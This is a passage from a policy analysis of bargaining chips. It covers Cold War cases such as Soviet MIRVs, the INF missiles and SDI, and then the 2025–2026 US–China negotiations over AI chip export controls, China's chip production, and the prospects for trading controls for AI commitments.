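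Officials' statements at the time are weaker evidence, because a defence ministry that wants money for an old project has a strong incentive to present it as an answer to the enemy's latest weapon, as the Soviet defence industry did with SDI.

### Soviet MIRVs

The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them in 1974, four years after the United States. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructed the Soviet ICBM force from the same Kataev papers that he used to study SDI. The deployment figures imply these approximate totals:

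| Year | ICBM launchers | MIRV warheads | All ICBM warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,166 | 80 | 1,240 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | 1,270 | 3,160 |
| 1978 | 1,416 | 2,650 | 4,260 |
| 1984 | 1,398 | 5,500 | 6,450 |
| 1990 | 1,398 | 5,620 | 6,460 |

The last column includes older missiles that carried three warheads but could not aim them separately. Between 1974 and 1984, the number of launchers rose by a fifth and the number of warheads fivefold. The United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads in the mid-1970s.

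American analysts began to say that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 per cent of the US ICBM force with only 210 of its 1,400 missiles. South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series* notes that opponents of SALT II used this danger as a main argument against the treaty.

Podvig shows that they overestimated the danger. American intelligence thought that half of the warheads on the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet flight tests put the figure at 350 to 430 metres. If a warhead has to land within a distance r of a silo to destroy it, and half of all warheads land within a distance c, the chance that one warhead succeeds is roughly:

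1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

Suppose that a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres and the attacker sends two warheads to each of 1,000 silos. If half the warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, each has a 63 per cent chance of success and about 140 silos survive. If that distance is 400 metres, the chance falls to 32 per cent and about 460 survive. In Podvig's estimate, the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier. By then the United States had built the MX and Trident II missiles, partly in response to a threat it had misjudged. Rathjens had worried about this kind of uncertainty.

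The Soviet MIRVs were less clearly a reaction to the American ones. The Soviets began work on the SS-18 missile in 1969 and on the smaller SS-17 and SS-19 in 1970. The Americans had been flight-testing MIRVs since 1968, so Soviet officials could have been responding to the tests, though hardly to the first deployment in June 1970.

Podvig's evidence suggests that the Soviets had other motives too. Most Soviet missiles of the 1960s stood in weak silos and were of little use except in a first strike. Officials argued over whether to keep them or build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, a dispute so bitter that it became known as the "small civil war". They decided to put multiple-warhead missiles in stronger silos. They chose three different missiles largely to satisfy competing design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos.

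The Soviet plans from this debate called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no increase after that. The Soviet Union had about 6,450 in 1984 and almost the same number in 1990. After the plans were made, Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, and Reagan began his buildup and announced SDI, but neither restraint nor competition had much visible effect on the total. The plans were partly a response to American missiles, which threatened the weak Soviet silos. But those missiles were already in service, and Washington was not offering to trade them away.

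This is evidence against Hayes's model, in which each new American program produces a matching Soviet one, and against the view that American programs of the late 1970s gave Washington much leverage over the number of Soviet warheads. The action-reaction thesis fits the technology better than it fits the numbers. The Soviet Union probably would have developed MIRVs eventually, but the American tests showed that they worked and that the United States intended to have them. Nixon had refused to trade away the American lead in MIRVs, but once both sides had them, they became a source of American insecurity.

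### The Soviet missiles moved forward in 1983–84

The Soviet response to the American missiles in Europe is a clearer case of a rival reacting to a deployment. On 24 November 1983, the day after his delegation walked out of the INF talks, Yuri Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would resume deploying SS-20s in its European territory. It would also speed up the basing of shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and put more nuclear weapons at sea within range of the United States. He said Moscow would reverse these steps if NATO returned to the situation before its own deployment.

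The missiles that moved forward were mainly SS-12s, with a range of about 900 kilometres. The Soviet Union already had them, so this was an easy response. It added little militarily, because the SS-20s could already hit the same West European targets from Soviet territory, although missiles in East Germany would give less warning. The timing, the new locations and Andropov's offer suggest that Moscow was reacting. The new SS-20s are weaker evidence of a reaction, since the Soviet Union had deployed more than 100 during the talks, before any American missile arrived.

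These counter-deployments gave Moscow a bargaining chip, and in 1985 it offered to trade them for the American missiles. The trade would have left the older SS-20s in place while NATO gave up its whole deployment. For about two years, events closely matched Hayes's argument. Both sides had more missiles in Europe than before, and each wanted concessions from the other in return for removing its own.

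Both countries then destroyed all of these missiles, which Hayes's argument would not have predicted. One reason is that the Soviet Union had started with hundreds of missiles in this class and the United States with none, so Moscow could make much larger cuts and still end up level, at zero. Another is that Gorbachev was willing to accept such an uneven exchange, which his predecessors had refused. The counter-deployment did not stop NATO from deploying its missiles as planned, and it won Moscow no lasting advantage, because the SS-12s were destroyed too.

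### Soviet answers to missile defence

Moscow threatened a much larger response to SDI than it built. The cheapest way to counter a missile defence is usually with decoys. In space, with no air to slow it down, a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defender has to tell them apart or shoot at both. An attacker can also add real warheads, make its missiles burn faster so that they are exposed for less time, or attack the defender's satellites. Soviet officials considered all of these options.

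McNamara had predicted that the Soviet Union would add warheads, which would have been the most dangerous response for the United States. But the Soviet ICBM force had almost the same number of warheads in 1990 as in 1984. The Soviet Union did replace some of its missiles with more accurate ones starting in 1987 and 1988, including a new version of the SS-18. Podvig dates the decision to develop them to 1983, the year of Reagan's speech, but Soviet planners did not specifically take SDI into account until about two years later, and one of the new missiles replaced a model that already had problems.

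In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched Polyus, an 80-ton test model of a laser battle station that carried no working laser. It turned the wrong way after separating from its rocket and fell into the Pacific. Work on the station had begun in the 1970s, so SDI may have hurried the launch but could not have inspired the project.

SDI is therefore a poor example of a weapon that set off a buildup. It was never close to deployment, though, and a working defence might well have led the Soviet Union to build the extra warheads. The Soviet Union needed only decoys and designs on paper to answer a research program, so the fourth condition can fail without anyone building much.

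### Critics of the thesis

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the action-reaction thesis in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), published the same year as Hayes's argument. He checked 51 forecasts of Soviet offensive forces that two defense secretaries had given Congress. The Soviet Union deployed more than the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and more than the top in 42. On average, the real increase was at least twice what the Pentagon had expected. These findings contradicted many arms controllers' belief that the Pentagon regularly overestimated Soviet plans and then built too much in response.

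Wohlstetter could not find an American race either. In 1974 dollars, the budget for strategic forces fell from over $19 billion in its peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of American strategic weapons also fell by more than half from its peak. He thought people missed this because Congress and the newspapers paid attention to new weapons but not to the ones the Pentagon retired. For example, nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers had left the force since 1956.

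He also objected to the word "necessarily". McNamara himself had refused to build a heavy missile defence because he expected the Soviet Union to respond by enlarging its forces. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences because planners underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make those defences obsolete.

These figures show that American spending did not rise automatically with Soviet forces, but they are weaker evidence on whether American weapons provoked Soviet ones, which is the question that matters for a bargaining chip. Wohlstetter's choice of measures also favours his conclusion. As he acknowledged, the number of offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, while their average explosive power fell by more than three-quarters. He thought it absurd to count a small warhead and a huge one equally, but many small, accurate warheads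 can be more dangerous to silos than a few enormous ones.

His finding about forecasts did not hold for long. In 1974, according to Podvig, American intelligence projected between 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, and even the low figure exceeded the number the Soviet Union had in 1984. American analysts had gone from underestimating the number of Soviet missiles to overestimating their warheads and accuracy. Either mistake could affect what Washington built, so the thesis does not depend on which way the analysts erred.

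In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021), Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne accept that each side took account of the other's weapons, but deny that the United States led the process or that American restraint would have produced Soviet restraint. They cite Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

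They support their case against a simple cycle with good evidence, quoting an official Pentagon history which found that neither side had developed its forces only in direct reaction to the other. But they go too far in saying they found no evidence that one side's restraint led the other to show restraint. Gorbachev responded to President Bush's nuclear withdrawals of 1991 with restraint of his own. Moscow also had its own reasons to act, but that was true of most of its buildups.

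Brown's remark also creates a problem for people who cite it in support of bargaining chips. If the Soviet Union built at the same rate whatever Washington did, an American weapon could not have made it slow down. A government cannot consistently argue both that its weapons don't affect its rival's plans and that building them will lead the rival to change those plans.

A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote, found that the Soviet Union responded to advances in American technology, but that the needs of its own defence industry largely determined how many weapons it built. This fits the MIRV record and suggests that a new kind of weapon is more likely than a larger number of familiar ones to win a concession, but also more likely to make the rival copy it.

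### Schelling's complaint and Cooper's reply

By the winter of 1985, Thomas Schelling thought arms negotiations often seemed to be "driving the arms race", according to Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). He blamed the habit of matching the enemy's capabilities "whether we like them or not". A government negotiating over equal totals has a reason to build up to the total, even with weapons it would not otherwise want. Kieninger similarly says that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a sizable buildup.

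SALT I froze launchers without limiting MIRVs, but it is harder to show that the treaty caused the warhead buildup. The Soviet plan for more than 6,000 warheads came from a domestic debate that began before the talks, and the United States had authorized MIRV in 1965. Schelling's complaint applies better to weapons whose sponsors openly justified them as leverage, such as the first long-range cruise missile for submarines.

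Cooper thinks building can also end a race by persuading a rival that superiority is out of reach, while restraint lets the rival hope to get ahead. He points out that for more than a decade the United States replaced its old nuclear weapons with similar numbers of new ones while asking for talks. But China's arsenal grew by about 40 per cent over the five years to 2024, to more than 500 weapons.

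He proposes a small buildup. The United States would add 25 to 50 warheads to its existing long-range missiles after New START expired, continue work on a nuclear cruise missile for submarines and ships, and prepare for a larger expansion without carrying it out. It would also propose a treaty with equal limits for itself, Russia and China, at or below the current American level. These steps are much more modest than the American programs of the 1980s and would give a rival less to respond to.

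But they combine a demand for equality with a set of bargaining chips, the combination Hayes warned about. A Russian or Chinese planner who assumes the worst plausible case would have to count the larger expansion the United States was preparing as well as the 25 to 50 warheads. Cooper's history also shows how a rival's reaction can come late. He thinks American MIRVs helped persuade Moscow to negotiate seriously about missile defences, and he later describes the SS-18's many warheads as a gap the United States needed to close. If the American MIRVs encouraged the Soviet ones, the weapons that gave the United States leverage also helped create that gap.

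Limited building makes most sense against a rival that hopes to get or stay ahead, as Russia may. China, by contrast, says it will not join nuclear talks until its forces match those of the United States and Russia. Showing Beijing that it cannot achieve superiority gives it no reason to stop short of parity, and more American warheads would raise the level it is trying to reach.

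## What has been traded in US–China dealings over AI chip controls

China has bargained over American export controls several times since the spring of 2025, though it will not yet negotiate over its warheads. Washington has suspended or loosened some of the controls, mostly to restore supplies of rare earths and other minerals that China had begun to withhold. Neither government has announced a deal in which China made an AI safety commitment in return for looser controls.

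### The official position

Commerce Secretary Raimondo refused in 2023 to negotiate over AI chips. The Biden administration kept that policy and the controls themselves until it left office, even though Beijing tried to pressure it by restricting mineral exports. In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. In December 2024 it banned sales of several minerals to the United States in retaliation for a new round of American controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

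President Trump's officials at first took a similar position on the best AI chips. In June 2025 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the United States might relax some semiconductor controls but not those on Nvidia's most advanced products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the same month that Washington was not exchanging AI chips for rare earths, but about a month later he described such an exchange.

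### Design software and the H20, April–July 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in car motors, aircraft and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. Some foreign car makers soon ran short.

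Five days later, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed this AI chip to stay under the 2023 export thresholds, and the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. The Commerce Department said the decision was meant to protect national and economic security and did not name a concession that would reverse it.

The two sides agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend the other retaliatory measures it had taken since 2 April. American officials soon complained that China was approving rare earth exports too slowly. In late May BIS told the three main suppliers of semiconductor design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers can't lay out billions of transistors by hand, so the restriction threatened Huawei and the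 other Chinese companies that design AI chips.

After further talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States would remove the measures it had imposed over rare earths once shipments began to arrive. BIS withdrew the software restriction in early July. On 4 July China's Commerce Ministry said that it was approving export applications and that the United States was correspondingly lifting restrictions.

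This was an explicit trade, since both governments described it in much the same terms. But neither was much better off than at the start of the year. The United States lifted a restriction that was about six weeks old, and China resumed sales that it had allowed without special licences until April.

It is less clear whether the United States traded away its restriction on the H20. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences. Lutnick said the next day that the decision was part of the agreement on magnets, and Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. China's Commerce Ministry said only that Washington had acted on its own initiative and should lift other restrictions too.

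The administration also had commercial reasons for the reversal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump a few days earlier and had long argued that the controls were helping Huawei. Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's weaker products would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. An administration that reversed a security restriction for those reasons would have found it convenient to say it had traded the restriction away. Allowing H20 sales may well have helped to restore rare earth supplies, but the main evidence for this is what American officials said after the decision, which contradicts what Bessent had told Congress before it.

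### A payment from Nvidia

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips in China in exchange for export licences. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down. The exchange was explicit, but China was not a party to it and conceded nothing.

Lawyers questioned whether the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The arrangement also did not strengthen the US bargaining position, because China had little reason to make concessions for AI chips that the US government now had a financial interest in selling.

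Beijing was not eager for the H20. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a hidden means of remote access or control, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. By late August Nvidia had received some licences but had not shipped any H20s under them.

### The truce of autumn 2025

BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that sellers need a licence to supply with certain goods. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. This "Affiliates Rule" closed a gap that had let a blacklisted firm buy controlled goods of all kinds, not just AI chips, through a subsidiary.

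On 9 October China announced licensing rules for more rare earths and for some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Its Commerce Ministry cited the Affiliates Rule among its grievances. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

A White House fact sheet of 1 November, cited by the law firm Paul, Weiss, listed both sides' promises. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and reduce some tariffs. China would suspend its October controls, buy American soybeans and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, these licences effectively removed certain controls that China had maintained since 2023.

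The one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule was the most explicit trade of an export control so far. Bloomberg's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called it one of the administration's key concessions, and Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) described China's steps as made "in return". The deal did not cover AI chips, and Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation of AI chips at the time.

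Most of the measures the two governments traded away were new. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks, and China's October controls were a month old, when they were suspended. Much of the truce fits Hayes's complaint about negotiators who cancel each other's newest programs. China went further by relaxing its older mineral controls, though it had adopted those in response to American controls.

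The truce has also been easy to renew in small steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". Squire Patton Boggs took this wording as a sign that Washington might keep using the rule in negotiations. The rule would return automatically if the administration did nothing, so the administration did not have to persuade anyone that it would adopt the rule again.

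Trump and Xi agreed on a two-month extension when they met in Washington in September 2026, according to China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026). The two governments carried it out in November:

| Suspended measure | Original end of the suspension | New end |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare earth controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
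| Chinese ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension, effective 9 November. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported the matching Chinese step the same day. China did not extend the third suspension until 24 November, after a new dispute over AI chips.

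### The H200 and Beijing's reluctance to buy

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell but much more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. It also required the chips to be tested in the United States before shipment to China, which allowed the administration to collect its 25 per cent as a tariff when they arrived from Taiwan rather than as a tax on exports.

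Trump said that Xi had responded positively, but he did not name any Chinese concession. He loosened US policy without first securing something from China, much as Carter deferred the neutron bomb without first securing something from the Soviet Union, though Trump, unlike Carter, expected payment from an American company.

China was slow to take up the offer. News reports in January 2026 said that Chinese customs officers were stopping shipments of H200 chips and that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing later approved some purchases, but in November Bessent still spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own AI chips and related technology, and was probably many years behind.

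Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, where Nvidia's better products were legal. The Straits Times reported a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent. These alternatives made permission to buy the H200 worth less to Beijing than the chip's performance alone would suggest.

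### The summits of 2026 and the remote-access rule

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed AI chip controls. They agreed to set up a Board of Trade, and China promised to buy Boeing aircraft. The Board's main task is to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of each country's imports from the other. These goods are supposed to be non-strategic, which excludes advanced AI chips.

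In September the leaders extended the truce and agreed to improve communication about the risks of AI, and the United States announced a dialogue on the subject. Bessent was due to take part in it alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026).

On 16 November, days before that summit, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced AI chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments of these products to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned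 buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

The rule's timing makes it look like an attempt to gain leverage before the meeting, but there is little other evidence of that. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), presented the rule as closing a gap in existing controls and, unusually, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, after reports of a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections, and critics of sales to China were gaining support in Washington. After the summit,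 Bessent spoke of the new restrictions as settled policy and did not suggest that China could get them lifted by making concessions.

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman had used that phrase to describe the rule. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But the White House's list of American promises in 2025 did not include a general pledge to stop tightening controls. The two governments had traded particular measures without agreeing on what else they might do in the meantime.

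The leaders were friendly at Shenzhen but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thought farm trade was an easier place to start than AI and semiconductors.

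Five days later China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, so the extension suggests that it valued the truce more than a quick response. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, said that Beijing had probably already planned the extension but may have announced it several days early to send Trump a message. Trump had just persuaded Nvidia to bring Huang back, and Wilder thought that Beijing welcomed the return of a leading advocate of AI chip sales to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai disagreed that the extension was a reward. He said that China was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce and could still retaliate if Washington went further. The Straits Times, which quoted both men, found no evidence of a connection.

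Another explanation is that Beijing hoped to negotiate the next round of controls with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blamed the new rule on divisions inside the administration and saw the president as their best option, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She thought stopping further controls was very important for China. If she is right, China might make concessions in exchange for a promise of no new restrictions, even though it has shown little enthusiasm for buying the H200.

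### Commitments on AI

The two governments have made some promises about AI, but not in exchange for changes to the AI chip controls. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration tightened its semiconductor controls about two weeks later, so China had not obtained relief from them.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached a broader agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries over AI and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned, in general terms, more cooperation on AI.

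The leaders may have reached a private understanding, as Kissinger and Dobrynin did over missile defences in 1971. But a secret promise to loosen the controls would eventually have to appear in licences or new rules, and the rule that took effect on the day of the meeting tightened them. China also had little need for a concession in return. Its promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions does not require it to give up a model, a data centre or any research, and the reports of the agreement mention no inspections.

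As of early December 2026, the United States has traded export controls in exchange for minerals and as part of wider bargains over tariffs and farm goods. It has also let companies pay for permission to sell. It has not traded any controls for an AI safety commitment, and there is no public record of it offering to loosen the AI chip controls in return for Chinese commitments such as limits on training dangerous models or inspections of data centres.

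### Bills that would limit the president's freedom to trade

Congress may soon forbid one concession Trump could make to China, the sale of Blackwell-class AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by Republican Jim Banks, would bar American companies from selling these chips to China for at least 18 months. If it becomes law in December 2026, the ban will last until at least mid-2028, leaving Trump at most about seven months of his term to offer such sales.

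Two other bills would accompany it. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would combat smuggling by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Match Act would press allied governments to match American controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, including machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

In July 2026, supporters moved to add all three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 9 December they were in the House's final version, and Congress was on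 course to pass it within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

A similar attempt, the Gain AI Act, failed in 2025. It would have required makers of advanced AI chips to serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Nvidia, with White House support, had it removed from that year's defence bill. The new bills gained support after senators questioned Huang on 3 December about whether Nvidia had complied with the controls.

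During the Cold War, Congress usually weakened a president's bargaining chip by threatening to cancel it, whereas the AI Overwatch Act would stop the president from giving one up. He could still offer concessions such as easier licences for the H200, which is below Blackwell's class, and a longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the truce expires.

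## Where AI chip controls differ from weapons, and what a trade would need

China could use far more computing power than its own industry produces, so it should place a high value on relief from US controls on AI chips. But the Chinese government does not want to depend on chips that Washington could cut off again, and selling China the chips would give it the capability that an agreement on AI might aim to limit. The controls are therefore harder to trade than most of the Cold War weapons were, though a small exchange may still be possible.

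### What Beijing would pay for

The best evidence that China wants relief from the export controls comes from Geneva, where the two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy officials who wanted the controls lifted. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. McGuire led US policy on AI and China under Biden and has an interest in showing that the controls worked, but the Chinese complaints are hard to explain if the controls had no effect.

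Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that by the May 2026 summit, relief from the chip controls was no longer one of the Chinese government's top priorities. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) attributes the change largely to distrust and industrial policy. After Washington's reversals on the H20, Chinese officials expect that the United States could also ban the H200 once Chinese companies rely on it. They also want a Chinese rival to Nvidia. Brookings compares this with the way China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, improved. Chinese shops put up with a worse service for years, and Mastercard processed its first domestic payment there only in 2024.

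Brookings writes that Chinese AI companies would be delighted to have more US computing power. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would also rather not rely on Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing. But any concession to Washington would have to come from the Chinese government, which is holding these companies back.

The Chinese government might concede more for relief from other controls. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those on equipment for making advanced semiconductors, from "transactional" ones, such as the brief restriction on design software in 2025. Better equipment would help China build its own chip industry, whereas H200s might take customers away from it. Because the equipment would help China in this way, the US government is least willing to give up those controls.

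China might also make concessions in exchange for a promise of no new controls. Trivium China thinks Chinese officials can tolerate the existing ones as long as Washington does not escalate sharply. Such a promise would not give China any new technology, but while it lasted, it would stop Washington from closing loopholes.

### Keeping the controls and lifting them

China will make concessions to get the controls eased only if it believes they would otherwise stay. They have survived a change of president, and Congress is close to passing a law that bans exports of the best AI chips. But Trump approved H200 sales to China without a known Chinese concession, and his government takes a share of the revenue. A Chinese official could reasonably expect more such relief if Beijing waited and Nvidia kept lobbying.

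Export controls are legally easier to give up than missiles were, because a president can lift most of them by issuing licences, without a treaty or a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The AI Overwatch Act would remove that power for the best AI chips, which would make the ban on them more credible but also impossible to trade away. China may therefore expect the controls that Trump cannot lift to last, and hope that he lifts the others without getting anything in return.

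A US promise to ease the equipment controls would be worth little unless the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed.

China would also have to believe that the relief would last. A later president or Congress could withdraw the licences, much as Reagan's successors could have refused to share SDI with Moscow.

### Chinese production and the compute gap

The fourth condition, that the rival has no cheaper answer than paying, depends largely on how many AI chips China can make for itself. The research group Epoch AI estimated the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100:

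| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power produced in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| The same in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of all 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's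 expected output in 2028.

These figures suggest that China cannot cheaply replace US AI chips for several years. But China does not have to match Nvidia's whole output, because Nvidia supplies much of the world. Huawei's best AI chip does arithmetic only about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. For the same money, though, it may move data to and from memory about as fast as Nvidia's recent B300, and that speed often matters more than arithmetic for running a finished model.

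Training new models on Chinese AI chips is harder. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried it and went back to Nvidia chips after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. China can still concentrate its supply on a few large projects. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia already holds 81,000 H100-equivalents.

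Smuggling is another way for China to get AI chips without making concessions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia AI chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough electricity for roughly a million H100s, so the smuggled chips may provide more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei makes this year. Enforcement can make smuggling more expensive. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

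Even a large gap may give Washington less leverage than it seems to. A rival makes concessions to avoid the cost of a countermeasure, but China appears determined to build its own AI chip industry with or without a deal. Easing the controls would reduce China's chip shortage in the meantime but would not save it the cost of building that industry.

### A bargaining range that can close

In the first example of the three-number model, the owner wanted a concession worth at least 20 (K), and the rival would concede at most 35 (A), the cost of its countermeasure. For chip controls, A is the cost to China of doing without US AI chips. If Chinese production improves until A halves to 17.5 while K stays at 20, China would concede less than the US would accept, and no trade would be possible, even though US AI chips would be as useful to China as before.

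If A halved every three years, it would fall below 20 after about two years and five months, so Washington would want to make the trade early and China would want to wait. K could fall as well, because a control that China can easily avoid does less for US security. If K dropped to 10 while A dropped to 17.5, a deal would again be possible.

Doing without US AI chips could become harder for China before new Chinese memory factories make it easier. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per chip to widen from about 7 times to about 17.5 times next year.

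Washington's own policy could also remove the room for a trade. Rhodium Group thinks the decision to allow H20 sales could lead to a "sliding scale", on which Nvidia may sell better AI chips to China as Chinese ones improve. The US would then loosen its controls with each Chinese advance, which would give China an extra reason to support its own industry and no reason to make concessions.

### What each side could check

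China could easily check whether Washington was keeping its side of a bargain, because Chinese companies would either receive the AI chips or not. Washington would find it much harder to check a Chinese promise about AI. Satellite images can show a large data centre, and analysts can estimate its size from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did for the one in Inner Mongolia. The images don't show what the computers inside are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which would require sellers and data centres to identify the users.

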